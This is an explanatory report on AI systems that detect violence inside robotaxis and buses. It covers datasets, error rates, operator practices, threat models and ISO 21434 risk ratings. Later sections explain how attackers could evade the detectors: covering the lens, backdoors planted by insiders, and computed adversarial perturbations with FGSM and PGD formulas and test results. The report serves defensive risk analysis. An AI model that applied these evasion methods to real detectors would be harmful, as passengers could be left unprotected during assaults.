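# Attacks on AI that watches for violence inside vehicles: threat models, defences and the balance of risk and benefit

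## What does an in-vehicle violence detector do?

An in-vehicle violence detector is software that analyses video, and sometimes sound, from inside a car, bus or train and raises an alert when it classifies the passengers' behaviour as violent. Interest in these detectors has grown with vehicles that carry no staff, such as robotaxis (taxis that drive themselves). A robotaxi has no driver to shout at a violent passenger or pull over and call for help, and the company that runs it (the operator) may have far more cabins on the road than people to watch them.

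Older research on cameras inside cars looked for distraction and drowsiness in drivers, according to Zeidan, Mishra and colleagues (2026) in *Generalized VLM-Based In-Car Violence Detection Leveraging Synthetic Data*. Driver-facing cameras in commercial fleets are part of the same line of work. Research on violence between passengers is newer and has little data, because assaults are rare and footage of them is private. Most researchers have therefore trained and tested on street and indoor surveillance video, or on collections such as fights in ice-hockey matches, none of which resembles the back seat of a car.

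An attacker can try to make a detector miss real violence or raise an alert when there is none. How hard each is depends on the steps between the camera and the person who responds to alerts.

### From the camera to a phone call

Suppose two people share the back seat of a driverless car and one starts to hit the other. A cabin camera records them, at 8 to 30 frames a second in the research datasets described below. Software cuts the video into short clips, which the model classifies one at a time, and often drops some of the frames in each clip. Zeidan and colleagues give their model 16 frames spread evenly over a clip. Violent clips in their main dataset last about 7 seconds at 30 frames a second, so the model receives roughly one frame in thirteen, and most of a quick slap can fall between two sampled frames.

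*Short-Window Sliding Learning for Real-Time Violence Detection via LLM-based Auto-Labeling* (2025) instead uses every frame of a short interval, in 15-frame clips. The window slides along the video stream, so the model keeps producing new scores. This captures more of a brief blow but gives the model little of what came before it. The model was tested on general violence footage, not footage from vehicles.

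The model gives each clip a score, in most designs a number between 0 and 1, which rises the more the clip resembles the violent examples in the training data. A score above a set threshold triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more assaults but also flags more play-fighting and hugging. A designer can reduce these false alarms by requiring several high scores in a row, but the alert then comes later.

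Some recent detectors use a video-language model, a large model that takes video and text as input and answers questions about the video in words. Zeidan and colleagues ask theirs whether the video shows any act, threat or attempt of physical harm, "even if brief, partially visible, or without clear injury", and require a yes or no with a one-sentence explanation. Like a threshold, the wording of the question helps determine how readily the model answers yes. The team tested several wordings on validation clips and kept the one that performed best.

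In a cautious design, the alert then goes to a human reviewer, who watches the video before anyone acts on it. The reviewer can speak to the passengers through the cabin's loudspeakers, stop the ride or call the police. Robotaxi companies already follow much of this process when passengers fall asleep, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). Remote assistants talk to the rider and check the interior cameras, and if the rider does not respond, company protocols often require them to call 911. Austin recorded 99 such calls in nine months of service by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and about 3% of them ended with a trip to hospital. Human review does not necessarily prevent needless calls, because an assistant who cannot tell over a camera whether a rider is breathing has good reason to pass the case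 on. Austin's dispatchers then treat it as a possible heart attack.

### Counting the errors

A detector can miss violence (a false negative) or raise a false alarm when there is none (a false positive). The counts below, invented to show how the usual measures work, describe 10,000 clips, of which 100 show violence.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
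| No violence | 99 (false alarms) | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of violent events that raise an alert, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, here 90 out of 189, or about 48%. Accuracy is the share of all clips that the detector classifies correctly, here 98.9%. That high figure is misleading, because a detector that never raised an alert would score 99%.

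Precision also depends on how common violence is in the footage. If half of the 10,000 clips were violent, the same detector, with the same recall and the same 1% rate of false alarms on harmless clips, would have a precision of 98.9%. Research datasets tend to be close to that half-and-half mix, unlike footage from real cabins, so a published precision figure is a poor guide to the share of alerts that a reviewer would find to be real.

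Researchers usually score a detector on individual clips, but an operator cares about whole fights. The detector has ten chances to catch a fight that fills ten clips, but it also has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm during a quiet hour-long journey.

### The University of Minho prototype

*Fusion Object Detection and Action Recognition to Predict Violent Action* (Rodrigues, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for shared driverless cars that combines a violence model with detectors for weapons and lost property. The team, at the University of Minho in Portugal, trained the violence model on its own dataset, MoLa InCar. Sixteen people acted out 58 kinds of violent and harmless action in a car testbed in a laboratory, while ordinary, depth, thermal and motion-sensitive cameras recorded them.

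*AI based monitoring violent action detection data for in-vehicle scenarios* (Rodrigues, da Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 6,400 video samples, 1,280 for each of five types of sensor output. The same performances evidently recur across the sensors, so there are fewer distinct scenes than samples. For the violence model, the team labelled 760 videos and cut them into 1,551 clips, 745 violent and 806 not. They then divided the clips by person, with eight people for training, four for validation and four for the final test. This is good practice because a model cannot do well on the test by learning to recognise one actor's clothes, but the test covers only two pairs of actors in one car.

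The team compared five models for recognising actions. SlowFast reached 55% accuracy, hardly better than guessing, and two others reached about 77%. The two most accurate were TSN at 95.4% and TSM at 94.4%, and the team chose TSM because it runs faster. TSM, the Temporal Shift Module, moves part of the information from each frame to neighbouring frames inside the network, so a network designed for still images can use movement with almost no extra computation. The paper's figure for TSM, 94.32%, is mean class accuracy, the average of its accuracy on violent clips and on non-violent ones. In a second round, which reports each model at its best point in training, TSM pretrained on other video reached 98.27% plain accuracy.

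TSM did slightly better still, at 98.85%, when the pictures were replaced with optical flow, a map of how each part of the image moves from one frame to the next. This less prominent result matters more for anyone thinking about attacks, because it shows that movement alone gave the model nearly everything it needed. A model may therefore succeed on this dataset largely by separating vigorous movement from calm movement. Plenty of vigorous movement is harmless, and Gallo's doctoral dissertation on a violence detector for buses reports joyful celebrations among the detector's failures in real service.

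The weapon detector is much weaker. The team had no footage of their own for this, so they used two public image collections, COCO and TAO, with an object-detection model called YOLOv5. Putting knives, guns, bats and other dangerous objects into one "aggressive" class worked badly because the objects look so different from one another. Separate classes worked better. The "weapon" class had only about 500 labelled examples, and it reached a recall of 0.907 on a test set with 43 more. In live tests in the laboratory car, however, weapon detection was very low. The team blame the small number of examples and recommend at least 1,000 per class. That cannot be the whole explanation, since recall was only 0.337 for knives, which are thin and get covered by hands, even though the knife class had about 7,000 labels.

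The lost-property detector runs first, because it can also recognise people. If it finds nobody, it keeps looking for objects that passengers have left behind. If it finds at least one person, it stops and the weapon detector takes over. The violence model starts only when there is more than one person in the vehicle. This order saves computing power, which is scarce in a car, but it means that the violence model depends on another model's head count. In the version that the team considered fast enough for real-time use, that other model had a recall of 0.707 for people. This was measured on public photographs and not in the car, where two passengers close to the camera should be easier to find. But if the model counts two passengers as one, the violence model never runs.

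The team also had to balance accuracy against speed. It converted its models to run on a small automotive computer and compared three levels of numerical precision, meaning how finely the computer stores the numbers inside the model. As precision decreased, a small object detector's time per image fell from about 23 milliseconds to 14 and then to 11. The lowest precision visibly reduced correct detections, so the team chose the middle level. A model's published accuracy may therefore differ from that of the version running in a vehicle.

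### What happens with unfamiliar footage

Zeidan and colleagues, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the German University in Cairo, returned to MoLa InCar to test whether a detector that does well on it also works on scenes it was not trained on. They reproduced TSM's high score and compared TSM with InternVideo2-Chat, a video-language model. They presented their results in Cairo in July 2026.

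To test on unfamiliar scenes, they used the video generator Wan2.2 to produce 673 four-second clips of pairs of passengers in a car, 332 of them violent. They checked every clip by hand and discarded those with a wrong label or visible distortions. They also trained a model on the generated clips and tested it on the real recordings. To adapt the video-language model, they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original network fixed and trains a small set of added numbers, here about 0.6% of the total.

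| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSM | MoLa InCar | MoLa InCar | 98.5% | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| TSM | MoLa InCar | Generated clips | 52.7% | 4.2% | 100% |
| Video-language model | MoLa InCar | MoLa InCar | 98.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Video-language model | MoLa InCar | Generated clips | 91.1% | 99.1% | 85.2% |
| Video-language model | No violence clips | MoLa InCar | 79.3% | 51.9% | 86.0% |
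| Video-language model | Generated clips | MoLa InCar | 90.5% | 80.4% | 92.7% |

TSM's recall fell sharply to 4.2%. It caught about 14 of the 332 violent clips and missed the other 318, even without an attacker. Its perfect precision means little because it raised so few alerts. Zeidan and colleagues suggest that TSM relies on motion and that the violence in the generated clips was too short and subdued for it to detect. A reliance on motion would fit the optical-flow result from Minho.

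It is less certain how much this shows about real cars. The unfamiliar clips differed from the training data in every respect at once, including being generated rather than filmed. The team notes that the generator produced milder violence than the actors did and handled thrown objects poorly. Part of the drop might disappear in a fairer test with real footage from a different car, but a detector that depends on one testbed's kind of movement is still a poor candidate for a fleet.

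The video-language model held up far better, but its accuracy figure doesn't show how often it raised false alarms. Its precision of 85.2% on the generated clips works out at about 57 false alarms on 341 harmless clips, or one in six. It had learned a broad idea of violence and labelled clips violent too readily. Without any training on violence clips, the same model instead missed nearly half of the violent clips in MoLa InCar.

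The last row of the table is the most useful to a developer who has no recordings of assaults. Training on generated video alone raised recall on the real recordings from 51.9% to 80.4%, with an accuracy of 90.5%. The team used real MoLa InCar clips to choose the best version of this model, but not to train it. The model still misses about one violent clip in five. It also occupied about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory on a data-centre processor, and the team leaves shrinking it to fit a vehicle for future work.

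None of these percentages measures accuracy in vehicles in service. In MoLa InCar, people who know a camera is there act out the violence in a stationary testbed. The researchers also split each violent video where the violence begins, so that each clip the model receives is either violent or non-violent throughout. In service, nobody marks that moment, and many clips will contain both the end of an argument and the first half-second of a blow.

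### How a moving vehicle differs from a fixed camera

Most surveillance cameras are fixed high above an open space. A camera inside a vehicle films a cramped cabin, where the daylight shifts as the vehicle turns and the view through the windows keeps changing. Two datasets from 2026 give some indication of how much the two settings differ, although neither tests violence detection.

Wermuth, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *PMOF*, filmed 67 volunteers in a small driverless rail vehicle travelling at up to 20 kilometres an hour. A fisheye camera on the ceiling, with a very wide lens, captured the whole cabin. Most passengers just sat, but some staged falls or fights. The team trained a model to detect people in the images and scored it by average precision, which combines precision and recall. A detection counted as correct if its box sufficiently overlapped the one drawn by hand. A model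 trained only on fisheye footage from offices scored 74.5% in the rail vehicle, with a recall of 69.8%. Adding footage from the vehicle and artificially varied copies of the images to the training data raised the score to 94.8% and recall to 90.4%.

The office and the cabin differed in camera height as well as movement. The vehicle's camera hung at 1.5 metres, whereas office cameras hang at 2.5 metres or more, and at the lower height one standing passenger can block the entire view. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of moving from office to cabin, including motion. In a design like the Minho prototype, where the violence model runs only after a head count, missing nearly a third of the people in view would affect the system before it checked for violence.

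In a city bus, one camera rarely covers the whole interior. *Multi-View In-Cabin Monitoring System for Public Transport Vehicles* (Gorelik, Karrow and colleagues, 2026), from a project of the Technical University of Berlin and the bus maker MAN, describes a full-size bus fitted with a laser scanner and four cameras whose views overlapped only slightly. The system recorded one or two people at a time as they sat, walked, drank, fought or staged an armed robbery. The bus stood still throughout, so the recordings show the effects of layout but not of motion.

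When cleaning the data from the centre-left camera, the team kept 8,475 boxes that a detection model had drawn to mark people and threw out 14,265. Most of the rejected boxes across the four cameras enclosed symbols or pictures of people, while others enclosed reflections or were duplicates. Because the pictures do not move, the team could permanently mask those areas, which solved most of the problem for that bus. A bus with different posters would need its own mask. These false detections would inflate a head count, whereas the errors in the rail vehicle would reduce it.

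### What operators have disclosed

Little public information is available about detectors in service. The best-documented case is Waymo, which does not claim to run one. According to its privacy policy, Waymo records video inside its cars during trips, but records audio only during calls with support staff or when a rider switches the microphones on. A detector that listened for screams would therefore have no recorded audio to analyse on an ordinary trip. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* list the cameras' purposes as checking cleanliness, finding lost items, helping in an emergency, checking that riders follow the rules, and improving its services. They do not mention automatic detection of violence.

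According to Digital Trends, a Waymo spokesperson said that the company uses its cabin cameras mainly to train AI models for safety, find lost items and check that riders follow the rules. The safety training could include detecting violence, or it could be limited to matters such as seat belt use. The same spokesperson said that Waymo does not design its machine-learning systems to identify individuals from this data, according to Engadget's *Waymo has 'no plans' to sell ads to riders*.

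The steps that people carry out are better documented. Under the policy that Waymo sent to FOX LA for *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns in Waymo* (2026), support staff may open live video during a trip "in more urgent circumstances". If a rider is flagged for breaking the rules, a member of the support team can review the video and end the trip, according to Motor1's *How Do They Know?*. Staff also speak to riders and call the emergency services, as they did with the sleeping passengers in Austin.

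It is unclear what makes a member of staff look into a particular cabin. Tom's Hardware, in *Waymo robotaxi calls cops on riders handling loaded AR-style ghost gun*, says that sensors flag an event and people then review it, but presents this as its own understanding of the procedure. Police accounts of a call in San Mateo, California, in July 2026 differ. In the account reported by FOX LA, a Waymo representative noticed the riders on the internal camera, while the one in NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) credits Waymo's "systems". Waymo did not reply to NPR's questions and sent FOX LA only its policy statements, so it is still not known whether software or a person picked out that cabin.

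## Who would attack it, and what could they reach?

A threat model describes who might attack a system and what each attacker could do. For an in-vehicle violence detector, most of the model consists of the attacker's goal, their knowledge of the detector, their access to it, and the consequences they would face if caught. The usual vocabulary for the first three comes from AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025). The taxonomy does not include the consequences of being caught, which matter a good deal when someone has booked a taxi under their own name.

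### Goals, knowledge and access

NIST groups attacks by the harm they do to a system. An integrity violation makes a model give answers that suit the attacker. An availability breakdown stops other people from getting timely, reliable use of the system, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its training data. Deliberately making the detector miss violence, known as an evasion attack, is an integrity violation, and so is inducing a single false alarm. A stream of false alarms can also become an availability problem, because reviewers who are busy checking them are slower to reach a real fight.

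Hiding violence is harder than faking it in one respect, because an evasion attack has to keep working for as long as the violence lasts, while a hoaxer needs only one score above the alert threshold, or a few in a row. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out that hiding a person in one frame may achieve little if the system picks them up again over time. Their survey does not cover vehicles, but the same should hold for a detector that scores one clip after another.

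Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its settings. Few real attackers know that much, and researchers study the case mainly to see how a system holds up against the strongest possible attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST calls everything in between gray-box. For example, an attacker who correctly guessed that an operator had built its detector on a published network such as TSM, the model in the Minho prototype, would know the architecture but not the trained parameters.

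NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to any normal user. That is true of an online service that returns a score for every upload, but a robotaxi passenger gets no score. The passenger can act something out and wait for a voice from the loudspeaker, without knowing whether software or a person noticed.

Alternatively, an attacker can develop the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the operator's. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, see this transfer between models as the reason black-box attacks are a real physical threat. They also report that perturbations designed for digital images usually fail in front of a real camera, because changes in light, angle and distance destroy their fine detail.

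NIST lists what an attacker might control or use: the training data, its labels, the model, the source code, the inputs to the finished model, and the ability to query it. A passenger controls only the inputs, and only by changing the scene. The other kinds of control require working for the operator or its suppliers, or breaking into their systems. NIST leaves attacks on the surrounding platform, such as the use of a stolen staff password, to ordinary cybersecurity. A threat model for a vehicle has to include them, because someone who can delete an alert doesn't need to fool the model.

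### Six attackers

The entries in this table are judgements about a typical case of each attacker.

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Cost of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger who plans an assault | A miss | Black-box; may know only that there is a camera | The cabin, the lens and their own clothes and belongings | High: prosecution, with the account and any video as evidence |
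| Passenger who acts on impulse | None that concerns the detector | None | The same cabin and lens | High, but they do not stop to weigh it |
| Hoaxer | A false alarm that stops a ride or brings the police | Black-box; can learn by trying | The cabin, as an ordinary rider | Moderate: loss of the account, perhaps prosecution |
| Outsider near the car | A stopped car or a useless picture | Black-box | Light and scenes through the windows, and radio signals at close range | Low: no account, though the car's outer cameras may record them |
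| Remote intruder | A miss, a false alarm or the footage itself | Black-box at first, white-box if they steal the model | Video, alerts or updates, possibly for many vehicles | Low if they are hard to trace |
| Insider or supplier | Any of these, or sabotage | Up to white-box | Training data, model, alert threshold or review queue | High: job and prosecution, but discovery may take a long time |

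*Weakness Evaluation on In-Vehicle Violence Detection* (Santos, Durães and colleagues, 2022), the most direct study of attacks on these detectors, describes a planned assault in which a passenger brings a device into a shared car to add noise to the video signal during the attack. The researchers, working at the University of Minho with the car supplier Bosch, tested noise that they calculated from the detector's internals, which the imagined passenger would have no way of doing. Because they used a white-box test for a black-box scenario, the results give a worst case and do not predict what a jamming device would achieve.

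A hoaxer can practise more easily than someone planning an assault, because a failed hoax looks like horseplay. The hoaxer can try again on another ride at little risk and learn a little each time about what brings a response. Someone planning an assault cannot test an evasion method with real violence without doing harm. They could act out a fight with a friend, but they would learn little if no one responded, because the detector may have missed the fight or a reviewer may have watched it and decided that it was a joke.

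Insiders and suppliers can compromise the system before a ride begins. NIST notes that a supplier of model technology could add malicious code to a model. An attacker could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern is in the picture. This usually requires control of both the training data and the images the model later analyses, so it would suit an insider colluding with a passenger. An insider with the right permissions could achieve the same thing more simply by raising the alert threshold.

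### What is different about a vehicle

An attacker in a car sits close enough to touch the camera lens, which is usually out of reach on a street camera, and can block its view with almost anything. The attacker also shares the camera's small field of view with the victim, so even an ordinary movement can hide much of the scene.

Rides are short, so an attacker has little time to study or tamper with the equipment unnoticed, but a patient one can spread the work over many rides. Short rides also leave defenders little time to respond. A reviewer who takes two minutes to confirm an alert uses up a fifth of a ten-minute trip, and the police take longer still to arrive.

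A robotaxi account usually identifies someone, which should deter hoaxers and anyone else who plans ahead. But it names the person who booked the ride, who may not be the violent passenger, and if the account is borrowed or stolen, it may not identify even the person who booked. A bus passenger may not have an account at all.

An operator is likely to run the same model in every vehicle of a fleet, so a method that works in one cabin will probably work in others with the same camera and layout. Attackers could also learn about the whole fleet's model by studying a single unit. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, include among their attackers an analyst who buys a unit of the right type on the parts market and studies it in a laboratory with no time limit. They write about vehicle control units, not cabin cameras, but the same reasoning applies to any detector that runs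 inside the car. To protect privacy, Santos and colleagues want the car to process the video itself and store none of it, on hardware too cheap to be worth stealing. But this design puts a copy of the model in every car, including those later broken up for parts.

Finally, the victim may be shut in with the attacker until the vehicle stops. This makes a missed detection more dangerous than it would be on a street where the victim could run or a stranger could step in. It also means a hoax can do harm by leaving passengers at a roadside they did not choose. But a victim with a phone can still call for help, so an attacker who defeats the detector has not necessarily kept the assault secret.

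### How vehicle engineers rate a threat

Carmakers already have a procedure for comparing such different threats in ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. A UN regulation requires a risk assessment before a new vehicle type can be approved. Engineers first describe the damage an attack could do to road users' safety, finances, privacy or use of the vehicle, and rate its impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They then work out how an attacker could cause that damage and rate the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high. When several paths lead to the same result, the easiest one normally sets the feasibility rating.

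A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces the standard's example matrix, in which an attack with severe impact scores 2 if its feasibility is very low, 3 if low, 4 if medium and 5 if high. An attack with negligible impact scores 1 whatever its feasibility.

The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility, and Breier and Hou show that the choice of method can decide the answer before anyone has looked at the system. One method considers only how close the attacker must get. It rates an attack over a network as high and any attack that needs physical access as very low. Another borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a scheme for scoring software flaws, and calculates

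E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

where V stands for the attacker's distance, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges it needs and U for whether a user has to take part. V is 0.20 for a physical attack, and the other three numbers multiply to 0.556 at most. E therefore cannot exceed 0.91, and any value up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both methods would give a passenger's hand over the lens the lowest feasibility rating there is, which makes them useless for a cabin.

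The remaining method adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. A lower total means an easier attack, so 0 to 13 points count as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low.

### A covered camera and a computed perturbation

Suppose two attackers want the detector to miss an assault. One covers the camera. The other obtains the operator's model, calculates a perturbation for it, and feeds the altered video to the detector during a ride. The table uses the standard's example points, and the level chosen for each attack is illustrative.

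| Factor | Example points | Covered camera | Computed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 0 | 17 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 10 |
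| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 1 | 44 |
| Feasibility | | High | Very low |
| Risk value if the impact is severe | | 5 | 2 |

Covering a camera takes no skill, and anyone who can book a ride has the opportunity. The perturbation needs an expert, whom *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) defines as someone familiar with attack techniques, hardware and the necessary tools. The attacker also needs the model, which is confidential. The window of opportunity is rated difficult because the attacker has to get between the camera and the model unnoticed. Breier and Hou give the same rating to a stranger who has minutes or hours with someone else's vehicle. Both attacks have the same impact, since a passenger may suffer serious injury while nobody comes to help.

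The gap is wide enough that a mistake in any one row would not close it. Even if the perturbation took no time, its total would be 27, which still rates as very low feasibility.

The gap could narrow if the model leaked and someone published it with a ready-made tool. A proficient follower might then need only a week and no confidential knowledge, which would lower the total to 18, or medium feasibility, and raise the risk value from 2 to 4. Breier and Hou recommend rating hardware attacks for such a follower by default, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and methods spread in that time. In one of their examples, a fault attack on a vehicle's start-up or update check scores 27 points for the first attacker but 11 for a follower, which raises its feasibility from very low to high. A printed pattern that worked from a passenger's clothing would make the perturbation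 easier still, since the attacker would no longer have to tamper with the video feed.

Even so, the covered camera would remain the more pressing problem. Breier and Hou say that one attack path dominates another if it can cause at least as much damage and demands no more of the attacker on any of the five factors. Disagreements about point values do not affect this comparison. Published attacks on car electronics suggest that simple routes matter in practice too. In the ten studies that Breier and Hou examined, seven attacks used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, and only four involved attacking a cryptographic computation.

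This may not hold in a cabin because it requires the attacks to do equal damage. A covered lens produces an obviously useless picture, whereas a successful perturbation leaves the picture looking normal. If the operator checks on every cabin whose camera goes dark, covering the lens no longer gives the attacker much time alone with the victim, and the perturbation may become the easiest attack left. An operator should therefore deal with covered cameras first and then rate the remaining attacks again.

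These scores are less exact than they look. In a worked example in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), the band for high feasibility is wide enough to include a step that takes an expert two weeks. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (2025), Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting expect different experts to give different ratings, which no points system can correct. According to earlier work on machine-learning models in automated driving, cited by Breier and Hou, a single value cannot express an attacker's effort.

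The method also tends to understate the harm from hoaxes. Röttgermann and colleagues note that the standard counts financial harm to road users but not to the company. A false alarm that wastes the operator's money and an hour of police time might therefore score as negligible, unless it endangers or strands the passengers. According to Breier and Hou, the standard allows a company to add categories for its own losses, and an operator worried about hoaxes would need to add them.

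### If violent offenders do not plan

One objection is that people who hit someone in the back of a car have usually lost their temper and have not studied video classifiers. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that violence can range from emotional to malicious, but they study the malicious kind and give no figure for how common either is.

The objection is convincing for computed perturbations, which require more preparation than almost any assault would justify. It is weaker for covered cameras, because a furious passenger can knock a camera aside without a plan, and a coat or a struggling body can block the lens by accident. Some offenders also do plan, such as a robber who books a shared ride to reach a victim, or an abusive partner who has used the same service often enough to know what draws attention. The objection does not apply to hoaxers, remote intruders and insiders, who need not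 be violent.

It does change the relative importance of attacks and ordinary errors. Suppose a detector missed one assault in five through ordinary errors, about the share of violent clips that Zeidan and colleagues' model missed after training on generated video. Suppose also that 5 assaults in every 100 involved an evasion attack that always succeeded. Attackers would cause 5 misses, and ordinary errors would cause 19 among the other 95 assaults. Attacks would become the larger cause only if they accompanied more than about one assault in six. Unless such attacks are that common, an operator with this detector would prevent more misses by improving its recall on ordinary violence than by defending it against expert attackers.

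## Can small changes to the video make the detector miss violence?

Yes, if the attacker has a copy of the model and can alter the video on its way from the camera. Under those conditions, researchers have made accurate surveillance detectors give the wrong answer almost every time, with changes far too small to see. There is less evidence that someone without the model could do the same, and very little of it concerns vehicles.

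An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the video designed to make the detector give the wrong answer. The attacker calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel will push the model towards that answer. The change can be as faint as ordinary camera noise, which brightens and darkens pixels at random.

### Computing the perturbation

The model receives a clip as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point in each frame. To train the model, a developer adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. An attacker who has the model can instead keep the parameters fixed and adjust the clip to increase the loss. Both use a gradient. The attacker's gradient gives, for each number in the clip, how much the loss would change if that number rose slightly.

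The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, uses the gradient once:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L)

Here x is the original clip, x′ is the altered one, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows to any one number. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so every number in the clip moves up or down by exactly ε. If the clip shows violence, a higher loss means a lower violence score. Shumilin (2025) explains in *Evasion Attacks Against On-Device Violent Image Classification Deep Learning Models* that FGSM assumes the model is almost linear close to the original input. When that assumption is poor, a single large step can overshoot.

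Projected gradient descent (PGD), from Madry and colleagues, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x(t+1) = P[x(t) + α × sign(∇L at x(t))]

The step size α is usually smaller than ε. The projection P moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest value inside it. For example, if a pixel starts at 120 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 and the attacker allows a change of 3, the projection resets a value of 124 to 123. PGD also starts from a random point within the permitted range, and can restart from several others in case one attempt gets stuck. It finds stronger attacks than FGSM, but every step requires another pass through the model.

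### Why such a small change is enough

A clip of 16 frames, each 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, contains 2,408,448 numbers. A very simple detector could scale each number to between 0 and 1, multiply it by a fixed weight, add up the results and label the clip "violent" if the total is above zero. In this example, the weights are a mix of 0.0005 and -0.0005.

An attacker who knows the weights can lower every number with a positive weight by 1/255, a single step on the brightness scale, and raise every number with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only about 0.000002, but they all act in the same direction, and together they lower it by

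2,408,448 × 0.0005 × 1/255 ≈ 4.7

If the logistic function converts the total into a probability, a clip with a total of 2.36 has a 91% probability of violence. The attack changes the total to −2.36 and lowers the probability to 9%.

Random noise of the same size barely affects this detector. About half of the changes raise the total and half lower it, so they nearly cancel out. The remainder typically grows with the square root of the number of values. That square root is about 1,552 here, and the total moves by only about 0.003. To match the attack, random noise would have to be about 1,550 times larger, or six times the whole range from black to white.

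The example also suggests that an attacker gains little by altering a single frame. One frame holds a sixteenth of the numbers, so altering it alone lowers the total by about 0.3 and the probability of violence from 91% to 89%. Real detectors are not linear and depend on some frames much more than others, so experiments are needed to show how closely they follow this pattern.

### The test on in-car detectors

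*Weakness Evaluation on In-Vehicle Violence Detection*, the University of Minho and Bosch study, appears to be the only published test of FGSM and PGD on detectors built for a car. The team found no public footage of violence in vehicles, so it recorded 640 clips in which 16 pairs of actors performed 20 scenarios, some with props such as a gun or a hairbrush. It used the clips from ten pairs for training, three for validation and three for testing.

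The team first trained its models on whole videos. When the team installed the models in a car, they raised many false alarms, because videos labelled violent also contain peaceful stretches. The team then cut the violent videos into five-second slices, rewatched them all, kept only those that showed violence and retrained the models.

They tested three networks. C2D is essentially a still-image network applied to video frames, while I3D extends the filters of such a network through time so that they respond to movement. X3D also covers space and time but is designed to need little computing power, which suits a car. The table gives each model's F-measure, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. The team tried the one-frame attacks at two positions in the clip, and the table shows the range of scores.

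| Model | Clean video | FGSM, all frames | PGD, all frames | FGSM, one frame | PGD, one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3D | 78.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.0–65.0 | 54.0–56.9 |
| C2D | 65.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 28.8–33.9 | 26.7–29.1 |
| I3D | 72.4 | 45.9 | 0.0 | 65.8–66.7 | 62.9 |

X3D was the most accurate model on clean video but the least accurate when the attack covered every frame. Its accuracy then fell to 0% under both FGSM and PGD, so it missed every violent clip and flagged every harmless one. I3D withstood the attack best, but its accuracy was still only 35.4% under FGSM and 9.6% under PGD, the stronger method. Choosing I3D would therefore give an operator little protection against an attacker able to run PGD.

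When the attack altered only one frame, I3D lost at most about 10 points and X3D about 24. C2D lost up to 39, far more than the linear example would suggest. The comparison is not quite fair, because the attacks altered the fourth or ninth frame for X3D but the third or sixth for the other two.

Santos and colleagues also blacked out the frame that mattered most to each model's answer, which they identified in four ways from the model's internals. This reduced I3D's score to between 50.3 and 52.3, and X3D's to between 50.9 and 56.1. Blacking out this one frame lowered I3D's score more than adding computed noise to a single frame did. A score of exactly 52.29 appears four times in these tests and a related set, across both models. A detector that gave every clip the same answer would get that score if about 66% of the test clips belonged to the class it chose, so the two models may have stopped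 distinguishing violent clips from harmless ones.

In related tests, the team erased a small square of the most important frame, about 3% of its area. C2D's score fell as low as 6.2, although blacking out the whole frame had never taken it below 23.4. The team does not explain why erasing less of the picture did more harm, and the reason is not obvious. In one illustrated example, an actor threatens another with a weapon, and the model's answer depended on the actor's hand rather than the weapon.

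### How far to trust those scores

The most serious gap is that the team reports neither ε nor the number of PGD steps. Without ε, a reader cannot tell whether X3D failed because of an invisible change or because of heavy speckling that any reviewer would notice. The reader also cannot fairly compare the results with those of other studies, which state the size of their attacks.

Some of the figures conflict. Under PGD on all frames, C2D has an F-measure of 4.9 but an accuracy of 0%, which is impossible because a model with no correct answers has an F-measure of zero. I3D has an F-measure of zero but an accuracy of 9.6%, which is possible only if the F-measure covers one class and all the correct answers belong to the other. However, the team says it used a weighted average of both classes for the clean test. The methods section also mentions a third attack, by Carlini and Wagner, but the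 paper gives no results for it. These problems don't cast much doubt on the finding that the models fail badly, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

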